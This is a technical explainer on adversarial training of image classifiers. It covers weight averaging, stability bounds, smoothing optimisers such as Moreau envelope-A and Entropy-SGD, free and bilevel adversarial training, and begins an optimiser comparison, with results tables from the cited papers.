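The decay rate τ is slightly below 1. The weights from j updates ago make up a fraction (1 − τ) · τʲ of the average, so their influence fades gradually, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) updates. For τ = 0.9995, that is 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128 (391 updates per epoch). The weights from those 2,000 updates make up 63% of the average, and the weights from the last 6,000 make up 95%.

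| Decay rate τ | Updates covered | Epochs, batch size 128 | Epochs, batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.9925 | 133 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 5.1 | 20 |

The same decay rate covers four times as many epochs when the batch is four times as large, so a rate that works well in one experiment may not suit another. Papers on adversarial training often call both kinds of average SWA.

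### Why the average tends to be flatter

At a constant learning rate SGD never settles, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Izmailov and colleagues found that it keeps moving around the edge of a region of good weights without reaching the centre. We would expect this with millions of weights. If noise moves each of n weights away from the centre by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the typical distance from the centre is σ√n, so nearly every point SGD visits is far out. Averaging m independent points reduces the distance to σ√(n/m), so averaging 100 points reduces it to a tenth. Successive SGD steps are correlated, so in practice the same reduction takes more points.

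On a quadratic loss, moving to the centre lowers the loss but not the sharpness, because the curvature is the same everywhere. The averaged weights are at a flatter point only if the region has a flat floor and steep sides. The loss w⁴ has this shape, and its curvature, 12w², is 12 at w = 1 and w = −1 but zero at their average, w = 0.

Real networks seem to resemble this second case. Izmailov and colleagues trained a 164-layer ResNet on clean CIFAR-100 images and measured the loss along the line between the SGD solution and the average. The SGD solution lay close to a steep rise in the loss, while the average lay in a flat region. The loss also rose more slowly in random directions from the average than from the SGD solution. The average had a slightly higher training loss, yet SWA improved test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than 1.3 points. They attribute this to a small shift between the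 training loss and the test loss, which raises the test loss less in the middle of a wide flat region than at its edge.

Averaging weights does harm if they come from separate valleys of the loss. The loss (w² − 1)² is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, but it is 1 at their average, w = 0, the top of the ridge between them. SWA therefore starts late in training, when SGD stays within one region.

Averaging may work for reasons other than flatness. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) cites an argument that SWA may improve generalisation whatever the shape of the loss. Another explanation is that the average behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. If a network's outputs change almost linearly between the saved weights, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the outputs.

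Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, support the ensemble explanation with three snapshots from one adversarial training run. All three had similar robust accuracy on 10,000 test images, but on average, each made 888 errors that the other two did not. Combining the networks can correct some of these errors. The argument that weight averaging does the same relies on linearity, but the work by Qin and colleagues that the paper cites for this linearity concerns changes to the input, not to the weights.

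### Batch normalisation

A layer with batch normalisation rescales its outputs using their mean and standard deviation. During training, it computes these from the current batch and keeps a running record of them for testing. The averaged network has never processed any data, so it has no record of its own.

The statistics recorded for the individual networks can be wrong for the averaged network. Suppose a unit receives two independent inputs, each with standard deviation 1, and has weights (1, 0.5) in one network and (1, −0.5) in another. Its output has a standard deviation of 1.12 in both networks, but the averaged weights, (1, 0), give a standard deviation of 1. Izmailov and colleagues therefore run the training data through the averaged network once more at the end to measure the correct values.

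Recomputing the batch-normalization statistics takes more computation in adversarial training if the averaged network is used during training, because creating adversarial examples for that network requires another PGD attack on the whole dataset. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, found that measuring the statistics on clean images worked about as well. They had expected clean and adversarial images to give quite different values, and could not explain why the choice made so little difference.

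### Averaging and robust overfitting

In the ReBAT experiments, averaging raised a ResNet-18's peak robust accuracy more than its final accuracy, so the late decline remained. Rebuffi and colleagues saw the same decline in a wide ResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. An exponential moving average (EMA) soon drops the weights from before the learning rate cut, and then averages only networks that are already overfitting.

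They then asked whether averaging would help more if the networks did not get worse. The table gives robust accuracy for three kinds of data augmentation, with early stopping on held-out images. The attack combines the two PGD variants in AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, a longer attack that aims at one wrong class after another.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
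| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

With random cropping, the standard augmentation, averaging adds less than a point. Without averaging, CutMix is no better than cropping, but it prevents the late decline, and averaging then adds five points. Earlier studies found that such augmentation didn't help beyond early stopping because they tested it without averaging. CutMix with averaging also beats an ensemble of two separately trained CutMix networks (56.4%), which takes twice as much computation per prediction.

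Rebuffi and colleagues conclude that averaging helps most when robust accuracy holds steady during training. The first row of the table doesn't fit this, because a network trained without augmentation presumably overfits the most, yet it gains 7.5 points from averaging.

The best decay rate also depends on the augmentation. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a longer average was always better with CutMix, but with random crops the best value was τ = 0.9925, which covers only 1.4 epochs at their batch size of 512. They attribute this to the worse networks that a longer average includes, but in a declining run the older networks are the better ones. The cut in the learning rate may be a better explanation. With τ = 0.999, the average takes about ten epochs to lose most of the noisy weights from before the cut, and by then the current network is past its peak.

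When both used weight averaging, CutMix achieved about three points higher robust accuracy than random crops on wide ResNets of several sizes, and the largest reached 60.1% with CutMix. On a ResNet-18, the gain was 1.8 points, and clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 80.6%. Small networks already have trouble fitting adversarial examples, and CutMix makes the task harder.

Hwang and colleagues reported a larger gain with ordinary augmentation, but they changed several things at once. They chose averaging because ordinary ensembles are hard to train adversarially. Examples made against one member are weak against the whole group, and vice versa. Starting from epoch 100 of a PGD-10 run, they averaged the weights from the latest four epochs at the end of each epoch and continued training from the average. They also used four times the usual learning rate and made misclassified images three times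 as likely to appear in the next epoch.

On a PreAct ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 53.0% to 58.6%. Without the extra weight on misclassified images it was 56.1%, so the averaging and the higher learning rate account for about three of the 5.6 points. Hwang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so it is uncertain how much of the other 2.5 points is a real gain in robustness. In Wu and colleagues' tests, MART, which also concentrates on difficult images, had higher accuracy than plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

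### Combining SWA with self-training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, smoothed the network's outputs as well as its weights. They first train two teacher networks, one on adversarial examples and one on clean images. A third network then learns to match the teachers' predicted probabilities as well as the labels. A teacher might give an image a 70% probability of being a dog and 20% of being a cat, and matching these probabilities makes the third network less likely to become certain about every training example. They start averaging the third network's weights (SWA) when the learning rate is first cut.

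Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, tested this combination with AutoAttack on a PreAct ResNet-18. They also tried a version that tunes the targets automatically. It minimises the loss on held-out images to set how much to soften the robust teacher's probabilities and how much weight to give them relative to the original label.

| Training | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, end | SVHN, best | SVHN, end |
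|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 47.4% | 41.4% | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| Two teachers + SWA | 50.0% | 49.9% | 47.9% | 46.5% |
| The same, tuned targets | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 50.1% |

On CIFAR-10 the original method removes the late decline in robust accuracy and raises the peak by 2.6 points. On SVHN it hardly changes the peak, and robust accuracy still falls by 1.4 points afterwards. Tuned targets fix both problems, and they prevent the decline even without averaging. With only the robust teacher and no SWA, the CIFAR-10 network peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%. This supports the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting more strongly than the small gains from uniform label softening did.

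Dong and colleagues object that SWA's success depends on when the averaging starts and on the decay rate. When they switched Chen and colleagues' method to an EMA with τ = 0.999, its peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 49.0% and its final accuracy to 48.0%. With tuned targets, the final accuracy was 49.3%, only 0.1 points below the peak.

In their results, the decay rate had a clear effect but the starting point did not. Averaging from epoch 0 gave almost exactly the same accuracy as averaging from epoch 80. At their batch size of 128, this EMA covers only 2.6 epochs, so the starting point no longer matters by the end of the 160-epoch run. It would matter for SWA with equal weighting, which never drops an early network. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* also cites evidence from ordinary training that SWA needs a carefully tuned starting epoch and averaging frequency.

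### Using the average during training

In the simplest form of averaging, the average has no effect on the training run. A mean teacher, a technique from semi-supervised learning, instead uses the averaged network to guide the current one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, add it to PGD training with the loss

CE(f(x′; θ), y) + λ · ‖f(x′; θ) − f(x; θ̄)‖²

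The second term compares the current network's probabilities for the adversarial example x′ with the averaged network's probabilities for the clean image x. In ReBAT's similar penalty, both networks receive the adversarial example. The attack maximises both terms of the mean-teacher loss. The penalty begins at the first cut in the learning rate, and λ rises gradually to 30. Applying it from the first epoch lowered clean accuracy by about four points, since the early averages are poor teachers.

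The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack column is for the best checkpoint, and the robust generalisation gap is measured under PGD-10 at the end of training.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.6% | 47.0% | 42.1 points |
| Teachers + SWA (Chen and colleagues) | 83.6% | 49.2% | 20.8 points |
| PGD-10 + mean teacher | 83.6% | 50.8% | 17.4 points |
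| TRADES | 82.7% | 49.6% | 26.2 points |
| TRADES + mean teacher | 82.4% | 51.2% | 15.5 points |

The mean teacher raises the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack by almost four points without reducing clean accuracy. On a wide ResNet, the gain is smaller, from 51.6% to 53.5%, and clean accuracy falls by 2.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the averaged network with one trained without EMA but with the same kind of penalty. The averaged network was much more robust soon after the cut in the learning rate, but the other was almost as robust by the end of training. Their robust generalisation gaps were nearly identical, and both were far below that of plain PGD training. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the reduction in overfitting, while averaging adds a little accuracy. With the penalty in place, longer averages worked better, as they did with CutMix.

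Weighted optimisation trajectories (WOT) replace the fixed averaging formula with learned coefficients. The method saves the change in the weights over each stretch of training, then chooses how much of each change to keep by minimising the adversarial loss on a small set of held-out images. A stretch that only improves the fit to the training images can then get a small coefficient, whereas SWA and EMA set its influence only by its position in the run.

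### Cost, and comparison with AWP

SWA adds almost no computation if the program updates the average once per epoch. Izmailov and colleagues estimate that the extra copy of the weights adds about 10% to memory use, because layer outputs take up most of the memory. Predictions take no longer than with one ordinary network. The methods that use teachers need more computation. Chen and colleagues' method needs a complete adversarial training run beforehand, and a mean teacher adds a pass through the averaged network for each batch.

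Updating the average at every step can also slow training noticeably. When Wang and colleagues tested their penalty on the top layer's Hessian, they measured memory use and training speed for a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32. An EMA increased memory use by 12% and reduced training speed by 20%, while AWP increased memory use by 36% and reduced speed by 33%. A 20% slowdown is surprisingly large for one weighted sum per update, so part of it may come from the implementation.

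The same experiments compared the two methods' robustness under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 networks also trained on a million generated images. Hybrid-L16 is a transformer whose first layers are convolutional.

| Network, data and loss | Neither | EMA | AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L16, CIFAR-10, PGD | 60.8% | 61.7% | 62.4% |
| Hybrid-L16, CIFAR-10, PGD | 61.7% | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| ViT-L16, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 60.3% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
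| Hybrid-L16, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 60.8% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| ViT-L16, ImageNet, PGD | 44.1% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| ViT-L16, ImageNet, TRADES | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.2% |

Neither method helps reliably here. Averaging reduced the hybrid network's robust accuracy with both losses, by 4.5 points in the worse case. The largest gain was on ImageNet with TRADES, but clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 72.7%, so the gain may partly reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. These transformers started from pre-trained weights, so there may have been less overfitting for either method to prevent.

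In the ReBAT experiments, averaging and AWP gave a ResNet-18 almost the same peak robust accuracy, but only AWP maintained it to the end of training. This difference suggests that AWP prevents most of the decline in robust accuracy, while averaging mainly reduces the noise in the weights. Both studies tested the two methods separately, so their results don't show how far the gains add up when the methods are combined.

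## Which gradient methods have been built for the min-max problem?

Most adversarial training uses SGD, like ordinary training, even though the adversarial loss can have a kink wherever the worst input switches from one to another. Several methods change the update to suit the min-max problem. Moreau envelope-A and Entropy-SGD smooth the adversarial loss over nearby weights, free adversarial training updates the image and the weights together, and bilevel training accounts for how the attack changes when the weights do. The smoothing methods and bilevel training raise accuracy under AutoAttack by roughly one to three points over the training they modify. However, most of these gains probably come from simpler techniques such as weight averaging and gradient penalties.

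### Uniform stability

Much of the theory behind these methods concerns how strongly the trained network depends on any single training example. Suppose we train a network twice with the same random choices, but swap one of its 50,000 training images for another. If the two networks end up with almost the same loss on every possible image, training is stable. Formally, a training algorithm A is s-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example,

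E[φ(A(S); z)] − E[φ(A(S′); z)] ≤ s for every example z

Here φ is the adversarial loss on z, and the average is over the algorithm's random choices. The expected gap between test loss and training loss is then at most s, because a test image could have been in the training set, and with a stable algorithm, including it would have made little difference.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to study robust overfitting. The simplest case is a convex loss whose gradient is never longer than G. SGD picks one of the n images at each step. With probability 1/n it picks the one that differs between the two datasets, and the two runs can move apart by up to 2ηG, where η is the learning rate. Otherwise both runs see the same image, and the step can't move them further apart if the loss is smooth and η is small enough.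 After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

In adversarial training, the two runs can also move apart when they see the same image. Their weights differ slightly, so the worst change to that image may be different for each. By the bound from Liu and colleagues, this can add up to 2εKₓ to the difference between the two gradients, where Kₓ limits how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The expected distance is now at most

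ηT · (2εKₓ + 2G/n)

and the generalisation gap is at most G times this. More data reduces 2G/n, because SGD picks the swapped image less often. It doesn't reduce 2εKₓ, because that drift comes from images that both training sets contain. If G and Kₓ are both 1, ε is 8/255 and n is 50,000, then 2εKₓ is about 0.063 and 2G/n is 0.00004.

The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so even in ordinary training the two runs can drift apart on shared images. For this case, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, summarise the bounds for SGD with shrinking steps as follows, leaving out constants:

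| Loss | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | T^q/n |
| Adversarial | T^q · ε + T^q/n |

The exponent q is between 0 and 1. (The 2022 paper's own bound for non-convex losses grows linearly with T.)

Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had already attributed poor stability to kinks in the adversarial loss. But their bound is the same for every perturbation budget ε, whereas the newer bound reduces to the bound for ordinary training when ε is zero. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the analysis to decentralised training, where the bound again depends on ε and on the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

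### How well does the bound explain robust overfitting?

Some of the evidence fits the bound. Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy fell faster under larger budgets. The bound also grows with the number of training steps, T, which is a reason to stop early. In the convex case, averaging the weights over the whole run halves the bound.

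Other results are harder to explain with the bound. In the convex case, it is proportional to the sum of the learning rates. With the usual stepwise schedule, the 100 epochs before the first cut contribute 95% of that sum, but most of the overfitting happens afterwards. In the experiments behind ReBAT, overfitting shrank again under the largest budgets, while the bound keeps growing. In Rice and colleagues' tests, extra training data removed most of the late decline, although the ε term doesn't depend on the amount of data.

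The ε term may not reflect a real limit on generalisation. In T steps, SGD can move the weights at most ηGT from their starting point. Within a region of fixed size, the average loss on a large enough random sample is close to the expected loss for all weights at once. For fixed T, the gap between training and test loss therefore tends to zero as n grows, even if the two runs end up far apart. Xiao and colleagues prove a matching kind of lower bound, with a term proportional to ε√T that more data doesn't remove. But it applies to specially constructed losses, and it limits how close the weights of the two runs can be, not how well either network generalises, since two networks with very different weights can both do well on new images.

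### Moreau envelope-A

Xiao and colleagues designed Moreau envelope-A to remove the ε term. It keeps two sets of weights: w, which SGD trains, and u, which follows more slowly. If R(w) is the adversarial loss, SGD minimises

R(w) + (p/2) · ‖w − u‖²

The constant p sets how strongly the penalty pulls w towards u. For one epoch, the program holds u fixed and updates w by SGD, creating adversarial examples in the usual way. Then it moves u part of the way towards w,

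u ← τ · u + (1 − τ) · w

and starts the next epoch. At the end, u is the trained network. The "A" in the name stands for the algorithm that updates w, which is SGD in all the experiments.

If SGD found the exact minimum over w each time, u would follow gradient descent on a function called the Moreau envelope:

M(u) = min over w of [ R(w) + (p/2) · ‖w − u‖² ]

The envelope's gradient is p(u − w*), where w* is the w that gives the minimum. The envelope has the same global minima as the adversarial loss, but no kinks.

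For example, if the loss is |w| and p = 1, then at u = 0.5, leaving w at 0.5 gives a value of 0.5, while moving it to 0 gives 0.125. The minimum is at w = 0, so the envelope's gradient is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. At u = 0.01, the envelope's gradient is 0.01, although the slope of |w| is still 1. With τ = 0.9, u moves from 0.5 to 0.45, then to 0.405, and gradually approaches zero. Gradient descent on |w| with a constant learning rate keeps jumping back and forth across zero.

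If a non-convex loss never curves downwards by more than l, p must be greater than l so that the penalty outweighs this curvature and the penalised loss has only one minimum. Swapping one training example then moves this minimum by at most 2G/(n(p − l)). The envelope is smooth, so no jumps in its gradient add a further term, and the stability bound falls to T^q/n. The proof also requires SGD to get very close to the inner minimum before each update of u, which one epoch on a deep network is not guaranteed to achieve.

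On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100 with SGD, but did not fall with Moreau envelope-A. The next table gives the accuracy of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The extra data consists of images labelled by another network.

| Training | SGD | Moreau envelope-A |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| TRADES | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial loss, extra data | 58.4% | 59.1% |
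| TRADES, extra data | 59.5% | 62.8% |

The gains are about the same with and without extra data. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for their bound, in which the ε term and the T^q/n term are separate. We would also expect this from any technique whose benefit doesn't depend on dataset size.

Weight averaging is such a technique, and the method already includes it. In the main experiments, τ is (t − 1)/t in epoch t, so u is the equally weighted average of w over all epochs so far. This is SWA with a penalty that pulls w towards the average during training. Setting p to zero removes the pull and leaves plain SWA, which reached 63.2% robust accuracy with TRADES. Eleven other values of p, from 0.00001 to 100,000, gave between 62.4% and 63.9%, with no trend. By contrast, increasing τ from 0 to 0.995 raised robust accuracy from 56.9% to 63.2%. The averaging therefore accounts for practically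 all the improvement, even though the stability proof doesn't cover plain SWA.

The penalty has curvature p, and at a learning rate η of 0.1, the stability limit on curvature is 2/η = 20. Training with p = 100,000 should therefore have diverged, yet it reached 63.4%. Either the program scaled the penalty down or the penalty had little effect in these runs. If so, the runs aren't a fair test of the smoothing, but they also provide no evidence that it helps.

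Xiao and colleagues also tested the method on a toy problem with ten weights and an absolute-value loss. The generalisation gap quickly fell to zero with Moreau envelope-A, but with SGD it stayed above zero even at 100,000 samples. The SGD result is surprising because the training and test losses should nearly agree with so few weights and so many samples. The plotted gap may include error from SGD not settling at the minimum.

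### Entropy-SGD

Moreau envelope-A looks for the single best setting of the weights near u. Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues developed for ordinary training, averages over all nearby settings instead. It minimises

−log ∫ exp( −R(θ′) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ′‖² ) dθ′

where the integral runs over all possible weights θ′. Each θ′ counts for more if its loss is low and if it is close to θ, so the objective is low when θ is surrounded by many good settings. A larger γ restricts the average to a smaller neighbourhood. The gradient is

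γ · (θ − E[θ′])

where E[θ′] is the average of the nearby weights, each counted in proportion to the exponential.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so an inner loop estimates it by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. The loop starts from a copy θ′ of the current weights and repeats

θ′ ← θ′ − η′ · [ ∇R(θ′) + γ(θ′ − θ) ] + noise

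In adversarial training, ∇R(θ′) is the gradient on adversarial examples. The first term in the brackets moves the copy towards lower loss, the second pulls it back towards θ, and the noise moves it randomly. The program keeps a running average of the copies. After the loop, it moves θ towards that average and repeats the loop.

Kanai and colleagues proved that this objective is smooth on any bounded region as long as the adversarial loss is never negative, even if it has kinks. A kink affects only a thin slice of the settings in the integral, so moving θ slightly across it changes the average only slightly. The smoothness constant is at most γ + γ²V, where V measures the spread of the nearby weights. The table compares the slopes of the two smoothed versions of |w| for p = γ = 1.

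| Position | Original loss | Moreau envelope | Entropy-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| −0.01 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.005 |

Both methods replace the jump at zero with a gradual change.

The practical version of Entropy-SGD is closer to Moreau envelope-A than these formulas suggest. Kanai and colleagues set the noise scale to only 0.0001, and without noise, each inner step would be an SGD step on the penalised loss of Moreau envelope-A, with γ in place of p. They also ran just 20 or 30 inner steps, which can explore only a tiny part of the space of weights. The theorem about the exact integral therefore gives little information about how smooth the estimated version is.

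They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the usual stepwise schedule. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs.

| Training | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with SGD | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| PGD with Entropy-SGD | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| AWP with SGD | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| AWP with Entropy-SGD | 50.5% | 54.7% |

Entropy-SGD improved every row by 0.6 to 1.5 points and took about as long as SGD. On the wide ResNet, it matched AWP in less time. Under PGD on SVHN, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 53.1% to 59.1%, but only from 59.3% to 59.9% when combined with AWP. On CIFAR-100, it improved PGD training by one point and did not improve AWP.

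These results are slightly inflated because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test images. They also conflict with those of Stutz and colleagues, whose Entropy-SGD network was less robust than plain adversarial training with early stopping, although it was more robust at the end of training. Both studies find that the method reduces robust overfitting, but they disagree about whether it raises peak robustness. Because θ moves towards an average of recent weights, some of the gain may again come from averaging. A comparison with an EMA of ordinary SGD would help to show how much.

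### Sampling inputs instead of weights

Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, applied the same idea to the inputs. Their method, ATENT, keeps the network's weights fixed during the inner loop and samples altered images x′. An image counts for more if its loss is high and if it is close to the original x, with a weight of

exp( L(x′) − (γ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖² )

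The loss has the opposite sign from the one in Entropy-SGD because the method looks for images that fool the network rather than weights that work well. Training minimises the average loss over the sampled images, while standard adversarial training minimises the loss at the single worst image.

Each Langevin step moves the image up the gradient of the loss, pulls it back towards the original and adds noise. This suits an ℓ2 budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, Jagatap and colleagues found that the corresponding pull acts on only one pixel value at a time and that training failed to converge. They dropped the pull and, in the last step, clipped the change to each pixel value.

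In practice, the result is very close to PGD training. The running average gives 90% of the weight to the newest sample, so training hardly uses the others. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise added at each step had a standard deviation of about 0.0001, compared with a budget of 0.031.

The results on CIFAR-10 reflect this similarity. A wide ResNet trained with ATENT had 57.2% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 56.8% for early-stopped PGD training, 56.6% for TRADES and 57.4% for MART. TRADES was about a point better than ATENT under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Jagatap and colleagues searched for the best stopping point for ATENT but took the other figures from published work, so its 0.4-point lead over PGD training is weak evidence of an improvement. ATENT didn't prevent robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy jumped when the learning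 rate fell, then immediately declined.

ATENT did better on MNIST. Under PGD-40 with an ℓ2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 76.1% for TRADES and 72.9% for PGD training. Jagatap and colleagues also trained networks using Entropy-SGD without adversarial examples. These networks had 19.1% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 19.4% for SGD. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy was 1.2% for Entropy-SGD and 1.0% for SGD. Smoothing the loss over the weights therefore gave these networks almost no robustness by itself, which agrees with the results for SAM at all but the smallest budgets.

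### Free adversarial training

PGD training nearly finishes the inner maximisation before it changes the weights. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, updates the image and the weights at the same time. Backpropagation computes the weight gradient layer by layer, and continuing to the pixels gives the input gradient for little extra computation. PGD training uses the input gradient to improve the attack but discards the weight gradient on every pass except the last, while free training uses both gradients on every pass.

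*Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) analyses a version of free adversarial training that draws a batch of images and gives each a random change δ within the budget. It then repeats the following m times on the same batch. It computes the gradients for both the weights and δ, then takes an SGD step on the weights and a PGD step on δ.

Each weight update takes one forward and backward pass, compared with about eleven for PGD-10. To keep the total number of updates the same, training goes through the dataset fewer times, for example 50 times instead of 200 when m = 4. The attack is also weaker, because the first of the m weight updates uses only random noise and each later one uses an attack aimed at slightly older weights.

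Cheng and colleagues ask whether updating both at once also improves generalisation. For a smooth loss between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 budget and learning rates that shrink over time, they bound the generalisation gap, up to constants, by

(T/n)^q for standard adversarial training

T^r/n for free adversarial training

with q and r both below 1. If T is fixed, both bounds tend to zero as n grows, unlike the bound with the separate ε term. The difference appears when the number of epochs is fixed instead, so that T grows in proportion to n. The bound for standard training then stays the same however much data there is, while the bound for free training shrinks.

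How fast the bound shrinks with more data depends on r, which increases with the number of repeats and the step size of the attack. If r is 0.5, a hundred times as much data reduces the bound tenfold. But with m = 4, constants that give q = 0.5 can easily give r = 0.92, and then the same increase in data reduces the bound by only about 30%. The proof also requires the length of the input gradient to stay above some lower limit. Cheng and colleagues found that it stayed above roughly 0.001 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The smaller the lower limit is, the closer r is to 1.

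In their experiments, free training had a considerably smaller generalisation gap than standard training after a similar number of updates. A version of TRADES with simultaneous updates also had a smaller gap than the original. Free training's gap may be smaller partly because it fits the training images less closely, since it uses weaker attacks and visits each image less often. They report a similar bound for single-step training, so their theory doesn't show that simultaneous updates are better than using a short attack.

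Simultaneous updates have also been studied outside adversarial training. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, proved stability bounds for them on min-max problems in general. The bounds are optimal when the problem is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser, which isn't true of deep networks under attack. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) gives a toy example with two groups of data, in which the adversary reweights the training examples instead of changing the inputs. With simultaneous updates, the model consistently reached the best solution, which was equally accurate on both groups. Giving the adversary up to 100 steps per model update solved the inner problem more accurately but made training less stable.

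### Bilevel training

Danskin's theorem lets a weight update treat the altered image as fixed if the attack has found the maximum, but a single-step attack usually hasn't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, therefore include the effect of the weights on the attack. They treat training as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains the solution of another. If δ(θ) is the change that the attack finds for weights θ, the full gradient of the loss is

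∇θ L + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∇δ L

The second term, called the implicit gradient term, measures how much a small change in the weights would change the loss by altering the attack. It is zero at an exact maximum.

In FGSM training, the term disappears for a different reason. The attack depends on the weights only through the signs of the input gradient, and a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign. Zhang and colleagues remove the sign from the attack:

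δ = clip(z + α · ∇δ L, −ε, +ε)

where z is the starting change. The attack now varies continuously with the weights, and the implicit gradient has a simple form if one ignores the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. A pixel value at the edge of the budget contributes nothing, because the clip holds it there. The values still inside the budget contribute α times the rate at which their input gradients change with the weights.

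Their method, FAST-BAT, first runs this attack, then updates the weights with the usual gradient plus the implicit term, which has its own learning rate. Also including the curvature raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.3 points at a budget of 8/255, and each epoch took about a third longer.

Zhang and colleagues describe FAST-BAT as free of explicit regularisation, but the implicit term is equivalent to a penalty. When the attacker and the network use the same loss, the term is exactly the weight gradient of

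(α/2) · ‖g‖²

where g is the input gradient at the altered image, restricted to the pixel values still inside the budget. With the learning rates they chose, the method adds 0.05 · ‖g‖² to the loss. FAST-BAT is therefore single-step adversarial training with an input-gradient penalty, applied at the adversarial example instead of the clean image.

They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and selected checkpoints by early stopping. The results are averages over ten runs, each tested at the perturbation budget used in training. Gradient alignment is a penalty that keeps the input gradient pointing in a similar direction for all perturbations within the budget.

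| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 82.4% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 12.5% |
| Single-step + gradient alignment | 79.7% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 18.0% |
| PGD, two steps | 82.0% | 41.7% | 68.0% | 15.4% |
| FAST-BAT | 80.0% | 45.2% | 68.2% | 18.8% |

FAST-BAT is the most robust at both budgets. At 8/255 its clean accuracy is about two points lower than that of plain single-step training, but at 16/255 it has the highest clean accuracy in the table. Adversarial examples from other networks succeeded against it much less often than direct attacks did, so there is no sign of gradient masking. An epoch took 61 seconds, compared with 75 for gradient alignment and 23 for plain single-step training.

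In Li and Spratling's tests on the same architecture, a gradient penalty at the clean image improved single-step training slightly less than FAST-BAT did and slowed it by about the same factor. We would expect roughly this result if FAST-BAT works as a gradient penalty. Li and Spratling's own method, AdvLC, reached a higher accuracy than FAST-BAT with far less extra computation.

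## Does it matter whether SGD, AdamW or Muon does the updating?

An optimiser turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Image classifiers trained adversarially with SGD are usually more robust than those trained with AdamW, the standard optimiser for transformers. Muon, a newer optimiser that many developers of large language models use, also beats AdamW in most tests. It is unclear whether Muon beats SGD, because in the main comparison SGD did unusually badly on the networks where Muon won.

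### One gradient, three updates

Let W be the weight matrix of one layer and G the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to it. All three optimisers combine the current gradient with earlier ones:

M ← μ · M + G

The momentum coefficient μ, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the updates are

SGD: W ← (1 − ηλ) · W − η · M

AdamW: W ← (1 − ηλ) · W − η · M / (√V + c)

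Muon: W ← (1 − ηλ) · W − η · polar(M)

In AdamW, V is a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. M is also a running average, and AdamW corrects both averages for starting at zero. The division gives every weight a step of roughly η, whether its gradients are large or small.

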